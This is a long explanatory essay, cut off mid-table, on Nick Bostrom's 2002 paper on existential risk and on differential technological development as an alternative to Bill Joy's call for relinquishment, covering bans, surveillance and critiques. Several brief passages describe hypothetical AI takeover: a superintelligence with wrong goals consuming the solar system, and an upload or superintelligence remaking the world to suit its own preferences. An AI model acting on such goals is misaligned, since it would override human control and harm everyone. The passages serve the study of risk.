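# Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" and differential technological development as an alternative to relinquishment

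## What does the 2002 paper say, and how does it classify existential risks?

An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin what people and their descendants might become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*, a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The paper defines existential risk, lists 23 ways such a catastrophe could happen, and makes six proposals for policy and ethics. One of the six is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. It is an alternative to relinquishment, which means giving up a technology, or the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous.

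Bostrom dates the first version to 2001, and that April he presented a draft in Palo Alto to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which had drawn up safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology, the paper's main example of danger, is a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom, including machines that copy themselves. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) place Bostrom's early work in a first wave that was openly transhumanist. Transhumanists hope that people will use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology, and the paper's definitions reflect that hope.

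### From scope and intensity to a definition

Bostrom begins by grading risks in general on three scales. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member would suffer, and probability is the best current subjective estimate that the bad outcome will happen. He then sets probability aside and combines three levels of scope with two of intensity to get six categories of risk.

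| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Global" here means affecting all of humankind and its successors. "Terminal" covers death and also irreversible harm that radically reduces the victims' chance of living the sort of life they aspire to, such as a life sentence for a person or permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Most later disputes over the concept concern the clause about potential.

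Bostrom counts a risk as existential only if the damage would be permanent. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be an endurable global risk, because humanity could recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities hit, but it would not be existential. He is less strict about probability. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but nobody could rule it out at the time, so he calls the first test the first man-made existential risk.

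He gives four reasons why ordinary risk management fails against dangers of this kind.

- People learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, and nobody is left to learn from an extinction. Precautions have to come first, along with a willingness to bear their moral and economic costs.
- Institutions, moral norms and instinctive fears all took shape around smaller disasters, and they may respond weakly to something that no one has ever witnessed.
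- Safety from existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, so markets will probably supply too little of it.
- Future generations have a stake as well, and how much this adds to the harm depends on how far one discounts benefits that arrive later.

The point about trial and error is the strongest because it doesn't depend on any particular moral theory. Bostrom concedes an exception in a note, which is that astronomers can learn a good deal about large meteor impacts from small ones. He thinks most of the serious risks on the list have no such precedent.

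### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The names of the four classes come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper. Bostrom separates the classes by reference to posthumanity, his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings that humans might become, who would have far greater mental and physical powers and live much longer.

- **Bang:** Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate.
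- **Crunch:** Human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- **Shriek:** Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimper:** A posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, slowly and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only to a tiny degree.

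Bangs are the longest category, with eleven entries listed roughly in order of how likely Bostrom thought each was to cause extinction. The first is deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. In this scenario, someone releases bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves until they have eaten or poisoned the biosphere. Bostrom thought such a robot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. Nuclear war is second, although he was unsure that it would kill everyone. He argues that a risk exists as long as nobody can be confident that the disaster won't happen. The third is that the world is a computer simulation and whoever runs it shuts it down.

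The fourth bang on Bostrom's list is a badly programmed superintelligence. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, and its makers might give it the wrong goal. In Bostrom's illustration, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A superintelligence that outlived humankind would itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so on a strict reading this outcome would not be a bang.

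An engineered virus ranks fifth. Recent evidence for this risk came from Australian researchers who, while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, had accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The next entries are accidental release of self-copying nanomachines, a catch-all for the unforeseen, physics experiments gone wrong, natural pandemics, asteroid or comet impact, and runaway global warming. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm assertion. He attached no number to any entry, so the ranking reflects only his judgement in 2001.

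Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs. In one crunch scenario, a collapsed civilisation might be unable to recover because its predecessors had used up the easily extracted coal, oil and metals. In another, a world government controlled by a religious or ecological movement might use advanced surveillance to stop progress permanently. In a third, which he calls "technological arrest", the technical obstacles to reaching posthumanity might prove too great.

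The crunch that has most harmed the paper's reputation is headed "'Dysgenic' pressures". Bostrom suggests that advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, reports a negative correlation "in some places" between intellectual achievement and fertility, and imagines such selection producing a less intelligent species over a long period. He then discounts the danger, arguing that IQ scores had risen dramatically during the twentieth century, that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence and health, and that natural human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the matter irrelevant first. According to the Taipei Times (2023), Bostrom has long faced accusations of supporting eugenics because of this entry. The newspaper also quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who calls longtermism, the movement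 that grew partly out of his work, "eugenics under a different name". In the entry, Bostrom does not recommend that anyone control who has children, and he concludes that the problem will not matter. But only the slowness of evolution and, less certainly, the rise in IQ scores count against the threat itself. When he appeals to genetic engineering, he accepts the premise and offers a remedy, which is close to what the critics object to.

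Bostrom thought shrieks, by contrast, had a substantial probability. In one, engineers transfer a human mind to a computer, and this "upload" improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else and remakes the world to suit its own preferences. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and founds a permanent regime on them. Flawed superintelligence appears again in this category, this time as a ruler with faulty goals. Bostrom admits that nobody can say for certain which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He also asks whether a long delay would be a shriek for people now alive, but leaves the question open.

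The main whimper has the most complicated mechanism, which Bostrom explains in an appendix. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people do. Minds that spent some of their resources on unproductive pursuits, which he calls hobbies, would lose out to minds that spent everything on competing. Play, art and perhaps consciousness could disappear without anyone choosing this. Bostrom thinks the only way to prevent it is coordination at the highest level by a single independent agent, a "singleton", which could tax the non-hobbyists. A democratic world government would be one example. World government is therefore both a cause of crunches and shrieks in the paper and a possible way to prevent this whimper, and he does not say whether one will form. He leaves the other whimper, slow conquest by an alien civilisation, to future generations.

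### Posthumanity as the standard

Bostrom defines a crunch as the loss of posthumanity, so a society that permanently stopped short of it would have suffered an existential disaster however well its members lived. He writes that without technology the chance of avoiding existential risk would be "nil", because failure to develop a technological civilisation is already a crunch. If people gave up so much technology, for so long, that posthumanity became permanently unreachable, their choice would therefore be a catastrophe by definition, regardless of whether developing the technology was more dangerous than giving it up. This does not apply to a narrow or temporary renunciation that leaves posthumanity within reach.

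Readers who don't want to become posthuman can fairly object to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) imagine humans living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, that future is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They argue that few people would accept this equivalence and that it ties the study of extinction to the values of a small group. To show how small the group is, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male and the median age was in the early thirties. They propose studying extinction and catastrophe separately from the question of which societies are good.

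Bostrom told his readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking, which softens the category's practical effect but does not answer the complaint about it. Bangs are different, because someone who rejects posthumanity altogether still has all the ordinary reasons to fear engineered plagues and nuclear war. Most of the paper's concrete policy advice deals with dangers of that sort.

### The 25% estimate

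Bostrom describes two ways of estimating humanity's chances. The direct way is to give each specific disaster a probability and subtract the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Adding up the probabilities of the separate risks gives the right total only if no future falls under two headings, and some of the paper's headings overlap. The indirect method uses general features of the world to constrain the estimate of overall risk. For example, astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a visible spacefaring civilisation must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, nearly every civilisation may destroy itself. Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only survivors can consider the question. Bostrom also draws on the simulation argument and on psychology, where he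 suspects that people underrate sudden extinction because it doesn't make a good film plot.

Bostrom concludes that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this his subjective opinion, and the paper does not calculate the figure or give it a time limit. Because the figure covers all four classes of existential risk, it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20% for the present century were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue. He also cited an informal poll of mainly academic experts whose median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. These figures also rest on judgement, but the case for paying attention to existential risk does not depend on their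 accuracy, since he thought even a 1% chance would deserve it.

### Six recommendations and maxipok

Bostrom closes with six recommendations, which he calls tentative.

1. Researchers should study existential risks and make the public aware of them; he remarks that scholars had written more about the dung fly.
2. Countries should build an international framework that shares the cost of reducing these risks, since many of them are beyond the power of any one state.
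3. Powerful states should keep a last-resort readiness to act pre-emptively, even against another country's sovereignty.
4. Governments and researchers should practise differential technological development.
5. Funders should support programmes that cut particular risks directly, such as mapping asteroids, preparing for epidemics and reviewing hazardous physics experiments in advance.
6. People who want to benefit humankind as a whole should follow a rule of thumb that he names maxipok.

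Maxipok stands for "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is one without existential disaster. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk is always present, since a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth today. The worst case of every action therefore includes imminent extinction, so under maximin people should choose whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near. Bostrom says this implies that everyone should start partying. Under maxipok, actions are better if they make existential disaster less likely.

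The 2002 paper bases the rule on the enormity of the loss, which Bostrom quantified later. In 2013 he estimated that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 100 million lives. He openly assumes that a possible future life counts as much as a present one, and the result depends on that assumption.

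Maxipok's weak point is that it also treats all okay outcomes alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example where this leads to the worse option. Terrorists have weapons that carry a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger but make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving future without that government has value V, declining the government gives an expected value of 0.99V and accepting it gives 0.95V. Maxipok still favours accepting it, because survival becomes more likely. The rule is safe only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless. The essay quotes Bostrom as conceding something similar, that the concept of existential risk is less useful where plausible futures vary continuously in quality. In 2002, though, he offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and said that other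 moral aims exist.

### The 2013 reclassification

Bostrom revised the scheme in 2013. The new definition counts extinction only if it is "premature", and it refers to the potential for "desirable" development. In the original grid, "global" covered both everyone alive and everyone to come. The revised grid adds two levels of scope beyond the global, one for harms that reach many generations and one for harms that reach all or nearly all of them. Its severity scale now runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and existential risks are those that are crushing for all, or almost all, future generations.

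Bostrom also replaced the concept of posthumanity with technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He based the new classes of existential risk on this concept.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering.
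- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that no one can put right.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

The later classification fixes several faults in the 2002 scheme, which had no place for a slow extinction of ordinary humans because bangs were sudden, crunches left people alive, and the other two classes required posthumans. Such a case now counts as human extinction. Replacement of humankind by machines without conscious experience now falls under flawed realization, which avoids the question of whether intelligent life has ended. The old whimpers are split by cause. Decay that follows from how humanity reached maturity is a flawed realization, which people today might prevent, while an attack by aliens is subsequent ruination, which they can do little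 about. "Dysgenic" pressures no longer have their own heading, but a note briefly mentions degeneration of the gene pool as one conceivable reason why a collapsed civilisation might never recover.

Bostrom also became more explicit about values. He writes that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive definitions, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement about what is good. This distinction makes the scheme clearer but does not answer Cremer and Kemp's objection, because calling stagnation a catastrophe is itself a judgement about what is good. If anything, the level of technology needed to avoid stagnation has risen, from enhanced human beings to nearly the greatest feasible control over nature. A contented world that gave up advanced technology for ever would still count as permanent stagnation.

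## Why did Bostrom think that giving up dangerous technologies would not work?

Two years before Bostrom's paper appeared, Bill Joy (2000) called in *Why the future doesn't need us* for relinquishing only the most dangerous lines of research. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his article caused a public controversy when *Wired* magazine published it in April 2000.

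### What Joy asked for

Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one machine or organism could become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also thought these technologies would let small groups cause mass destruction. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and, at least for a time, closely guarded information, but releasing an engineered plague might take only knowledge. While governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, companies competing for profit were doing nearly all the work on the new technologies.

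Before settling on relinquishment, Joy considered leaving Earth and building defences. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a defence called an "active shield", an immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He thought that nobody could build shields against any of the three technologies in time, and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous as the threat. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

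Joy modelled his proposal on the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. American officials had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and extended to computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would get new protection for their intellectual property in return for openness. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if doing so harmed them personally. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

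Joy didn't list what people should give up. He thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took care, so he was not against all genetic engineering. He also wrote that humanity would have to agree on what it wanted before it could know what to relinquish, which makes his proposal hard to assess. In May 2000 the transhumanist writer Max More dismissed Joy's thoughts on relinquishment as unrealistic in a reply titled *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*.

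Bostrom cites Joy's article in a note and thanks Joy for discussions, but he never uses the word "relinquishment" and instead makes an argument about bans. He and Joy largely agreed about the danger, including that small laboratories could develop dangerous technologies without rare materials. Joy concluded that people should stop before they had the knowledge, but Bostrom concluded that nobody could reliably stop everyone. Bostrom wanted to build defences first, while Joy thought defences were unachievable.

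### The argument about bans

Bostrom's argument takes one paragraph and has four steps.

1. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, governments probably cannot prevent its development.
2. A completely watertight ban is exceedingly difficult to achieve in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories.
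3. With some technologies, such as destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal to everyone.
4. Bans are therefore not enough to protect humanity from those technologies.

Bostrom argued that even if most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology, a few less scrupulous ones could go ahead. Paying them to join a treaty might not work either, because each country can hold out for a better price, even when everyone would gain from full membership. Knowledge is even harder to contain. The Australian mousepox researchers, for example, soon published their work openly, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could contain the results of open biotechnology research, however dangerous they were. His doubt applies directly to Joy's plan to restrict knowledge.

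Bostrom says that imperfect enforcement may be enough for a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. The damage depends on the total quantity released, so a few cheats do little harm if nearly everyone else complies. A ban on self-copying nanobots would have to prevent every release, because the first one released can make all the others.

A made-up example shows how much work the number of actors does. Suppose that 200 laboratories or states could build a banned device and that each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the ban in any year, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one breach in a year is

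1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

even though each actor is 99.9% reliable. Over ten years it is about 86%. With only 20 capable actors, the yearly chance falls to about 2% and the ten-year chance to about 18%. The general point appears in a note to Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019): when many actors can each take a step on their own, the probability that someone takes it approaches one as their number grows.

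The example supports Bostrom's claim that a ban cannot give lasting safety when many actors are capable of breaking it, but it gives much less support to the idea that bans are not worth having. If engineers needed ten years to build a defence, a ban on 20 actors would have about an 82% chance of lasting that long. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes the yearly risk stays constant, and scientific progress would make cheating easier over time. Still, an imperfect ban can give engineers useful time, especially if governments can keep the number of capable actors small.

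Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, makes a similar complaint, calling Bostrom's paragraph "overly dismissive" of partial solutions. He points out that the locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. The comparison is imperfect, because a household can recover from a burglary and nobody recovers from extinction. But a lock is still useful when a breach would be severe, and the severity is a reason to add other protections.

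Nielsen also questions whether a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Public opposition did not stop nuclear power as a whole, but he thinks it plausible that, without any legislative ban, it stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology that could have made a great deal of money, by raising the cost of development until companies stayed away. Nielsen anticipates the reply that these technologies then had no large commercial potential. He is right that this reply concedes his point, since it means that political choices can help determine whether the first step of Bostrom's argument applies.

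Nielsen's other example, which concerns proliferation, is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks competitors might need well over a decade to match the company. Such a bottleneck reduces the number of capable actors, but only until someone else learns to make the machines.

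### How past bans fared

Past attempts to restrict technologies provide some evidence on when bans hold. Sandberg, who was a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveys such attempts in *Differential Technology Development*. His cases include the following.

| Technology | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | US export controls in the 1990s | Largely failed, because computer code crosses borders easily |
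| Recreational drugs | Decades of prohibition in most of the world | Production and use remain widespread, but scientific research on the drugs fell drastically |
| Weather modification for war | International convention of 1977 | Nobody has a militarily useful version |
| Blinding laser weapons | Protocol of 1995, in force from 1998 | Interest seems low, though weapons that dazzle may partly get round the rule |
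| Nuclear weapons | Controls on materials, processes and components, backed by political pressure | The basic secrets spread, but the controls slowed proliferation |
| Biological weapons | Treaty without an enforcement system | A strong taboo seems to limit their spread, but the risk may be growing |
| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries | Held, apparently because very few people want it |

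Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

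These are selected cases, and some of the successes are weak evidence. Cloning and weather weapons show only that governments can prevent things that hardly anyone wants to do or knows how to do. Nuclear weapons are a better test because several states have wanted them badly, but the scarcity of fissile material explains much of the success in limiting their spread. Any such survey may also miss cases of successful secrecy, since outsiders would not hear of them.

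The evidence therefore fits Bostrom's argument fairly well for technologies that are cheap, easy to hide and in demand. It supports Joy less, because his main example of relinquishment, the treaty on biological weapons, covers weapons with little commercial use, and he himself admitted that the new technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military ones. However, Sandberg found that research and commercialisation are easier to restrict than the technologies themselves, because scientists mostly work in the open, for organisations that obey the law, and depend on funding. This finding supports Joy, who wanted to act at that stage. Even then, work can move elsewhere. When Congress barred federal money in 1996 for research that harms or destroys human embryos, private funders continued to pay for it, and some states later provided money to keep the researchers from going abroad.

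### A temporary limit backed by force

Despite his doubts about bans, Bostrom thought one technology might need strict control. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision. Dangerous replicators are much easier to design than a defence against them, and the plans may already be on the internet. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers. In this scenario, he writes, the only option is to prevent the spread of assemblers until somebody has deployed reliable countermeasures.

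Bostrom doesn't think this would require a ban on assemblers. Governments would instead limit how assemblers are used, "temporarily but effectively", and monitor them thoroughly. They would first press countries that refused to join. If that failed, they would use or threaten force, even against a country that had attacked nobody. Bostrom argues that developing the technology without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He adds that the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked.

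Like a ban, these limits would have to be nearly impossible to evade, but Bostrom's objections to bans apply less to them because they would be temporary and would begin while few laboratories had the machine. They would also allow profitable uses, so fewer countries would have reason to refuse them. In the made-up example, Bostrom would want to keep the number of actors near 20 until the defence was ready, after which the number would no longer matter. If the defence never arrived, the limits would have to become permanent, with all the weaknesses he had identified in bans.

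Another serious weakness of the plan is that Bostrom gives no procedure for deciding when the danger justifies an attack. He requires a high probability of existential catastrophe, but a powerful state could persuade itself that a rival posed such a risk. He does want democracies to debate the moral question in advance, because he thinks they would otherwise find it hard to act before any visible disaster.

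### Who has to prove safety

Some people would instead forbid dangerous work until its developers had shown that it was safe. This is one version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they are certain it will happen. Bostrom accepts what he calls the core of the principle, that decisions must rest on the best current estimate of a risk, even if the danger later turns out not to be real. But he says in a note that stronger interpretations, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof, can easily become "unreasonably simplistic". He cites an article in *Science* for this rather than arguing it himself.

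The first atomic test shows what he may have had in mind. According to Joy, a revised calculation before the test put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A rule that developers must prove safety doesn't settle whether that figure was low enough. Somebody has to choose a standard of proof, and a sensible standard depends on what people stand to lose by going ahead and by waiting. No developer could meet a standard of certainty, so requiring it would block vaccines as well as weapons.

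A supporter of the rule could reply that Bostrom's phrase "can easily become" leaves room for a better-designed version. Regulators could demand proof only where a mistake might be irreversible, and ask developers to show that the risk is below a stated threshold. Bostrom's own premises support something like this, since he rules out trial and error as a way of handling extinction. He also complains that safety reviews of physics experiments often rely on scientists with a personal stake in going ahead, and proposes a public watchdog that could commission independent reviews in advance.

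Placing the burden of proof on developers is a convincing answer where a regulator has real authority. It does not solve the enforcement problem, because a developer in a country that ignores the rule does not have to prove anything. Bostrom's argument about bans concerns developers who do not obey the law.

### If everything gets invented anyway

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) went further and proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If funders neglect a line of research, others may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If so, a ban on one technology would only postpone it.

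Bostrom offers this as a conjecture and describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Sandberg adds that, strictly speaking, people cannot build every possible machine, because resources are finite and the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. He thinks the conjecture is about whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that someone in it wanted. He mentions Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which anticipated the helicopter by centuries, and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer of the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991. Such examples make the conjecture plausible but cannot establish it, because people seldom remember inventions that nobody made.

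The conjecture concerns only what people will eventually be able to do, not whether they will do it, so it doesn't imply that steering technology is pointless. Bostrom says that the results may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and culture they arrive in, and the choices people make. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could have been developed before long sea voyages and could then have prevented the vast epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

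Individual researchers often make a personal version of the futility argument, that if they don't develop a technology, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that a scientist's work normally has some effect on when a discovery happens. If it had none, the work would be a waste of time and the scientist should stop anyway. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology is dangerous until a defence exists. The reply is more persuasive for scientists who want to advance knowledge than for those who want a salary or a prize, which they can get without affecting the date of the discovery.

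The importance of timing also strengthens the case for temporary bans. If delay is valuable, the completion conjecture only undermines the idea that a ban could remove a danger permanently.

### From bans to surveillance

Bostrom discussed relinquishment by name in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation need not mean extinction and could be, for example, the death of 15% of the world's people. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable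 to be confident that it is false.

To show how a ban might fail, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery are enough for a bomb. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the United States bans nuclear physics anyway, the physicists who lose their field wonder what the danger was, and some work it out. Others leak the secret, or scientists abroad discover it themselves. Joy's hope of limiting the pursuit of knowledge would face the same difficulties if the dangerous idea were this simple.

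Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". It would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, and success would amount to permanent stagnation. But he thinks it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of work. He tells researchers not to work on biological weapons or on laser methods of enriching uranium. Laser enrichment could make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it could also make bombs easier to build. Here he agrees with Joy. He doubts that such restraint could be enough when a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or when attackers would keep the advantage for ever.

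Bostrom's general solution is to change the conditions that let people evade bans. States would need policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction, and the world would need a way to make every state cooperate when the stakes were highest. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10%, because with many such weapons the few who remained would still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

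Bostrom's most extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues that governments might have to build it before they knew of a specific threat, since a dangerous discovery could leave them only days or hours to respond.

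Such a system could itself lead to disaster. In 2002 Bostrom listed a permanent repressive world regime among the existential risks, and in 2019 he acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. He therefore offered the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but left open whether they would be desirable overall. He suggested starting with narrower measures. For example, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

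## How is differential technological development supposed to reduce risk, and can it be applied?

Governments that cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to influence when it arrives. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people have some power over how fast technologies develop and perhaps over their order, though the extent of that power depends "on how we define 'we'". Differential technological development means using that power to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to the "implementation" of technologies. His 2019 version, which Nielsen also quotes, refers instead to their "development" and adds technologies that protect against natural dangers.

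### The period of vulnerability

Bostrom used the term "period of vulnerability" for the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the deployment of an adequate defence. Delaying the technology or speeding up the defence shortens this period, and if the defence comes first, there is no such period.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10, an adequate defence arrives in year 18, and the chance of disaster in each year between them is 2%. The chance of disaster over the eight years is

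1 − (1 − 0.02)⁸ ≈ 15%

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 18 | 8 | 15% |
| Defence three years earlier | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 10% |
| Danger two years later | Year 12 | Year 18 | 6 | 11% |
| Both of these | Year 12 | Year 15 | 3 | 6% |
| Danger and defence both five years later | Year 15 | Year 23 | 8 | 15% |

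Moving both dates by the same number of years changes only when the exposure happens, so the strategy has to be differential. General enthusiasm for technology, or general hostility to it, doesn't shorten the exposure. Temporary controls on a dangerous technology lower the yearly risk instead. If they halved it to 1%, the total risk over the eight years would be about 8%.

The example assumes that the defence ends the danger. If it only halved the yearly chance, people would still face a 1% risk every year after year 18, or about 40% over 50 years. Bostrom saw no guarantee that biological defences would keep pace with attacks. He also thought that states with nanotechnology might enter an arms race even if defences against a limited attack came first. A partial defence is worth having, but it ends the period of vulnerability only if people keep improving it.

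### What Bostrom wanted to speed up and slow down

For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities spread to many independent powers, which could happen some time after their invention. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of delivering them for as long as possible. The biological list is much easier to act on because manufacturers already made every kind of defensive product on it in 2002, whereas a worldwide immune system against nanobots was only an idea.

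Bostrom called advances that help attackers and defenders equally "neutral" for security, though he thought they might still help against natural hazards. He made an exception for "countries we identify as responsible", whose neutral advances he welcomed because they would increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. This exception is the least convincing part of his advice, because most governments consider themselves responsible, so rivals who followed it would all push ahead with the same technologies. It also conflicts with his recommendation, later in the paper, that countries gradually stop seeking security through unilateral strength and build an international system that can prevent arms races.

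Bostrom thinks intelligence augmentation, information technology, surveillance and superintelligence could each protect against many dangers at once, though the timing of superintelligence raises problems of its own. The first three could make people smarter, individually and collectively, and make regulations easier to enforce. In a note, he admits that wicked people could use enhanced intelligence and dictatorships could use surveillance, but he still thinks the technologies are worth promoting on balance. He wants surveillance to come with the two-way transparency proposed by the writer David Brin, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. Without this safeguard, surveillance could help entrench a repressive regime. The safeguard is a political arrangement, and faster progress in cameras does nothing to bring it about.

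### How later writers changed the idea

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge in 2012. Their term "differential intellectual progress" means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this means work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capabilities. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik adopts the general idea but would replace "risk" with "suffering". He wants to advance philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation, and he suspects that faster technological development does more harm than good overall, with plenty of exceptions.

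Tomasik's argument challenges the last row of the table. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so quickly that they came close to building general AI. He thinks their institutions and beliefs would also have improved quickly, but less than they did over the centuries of experience people actually had. If people handle a danger better after preparing for longer, delaying everything by the same amount lowers the yearly 2% risk and therefore the total. Tomasik also gives the counterargument that present conditions are fairly good and might deteriorate during the delay, for example through a cold war between the United States and China. A uniform delay therefore leaves the total risk unchanged only if the world would cope equally well whenever the danger arrived.

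Sandberg's chapter on the subject draws partly on a preprint that he posted in 2022 with Sandbrink, Hobbs and two other colleagues to introduce the idea to more researchers and officials. They distinguish four kinds of technology in the preprint, and Sandberg's chapter gives examples of them.

| Kind | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
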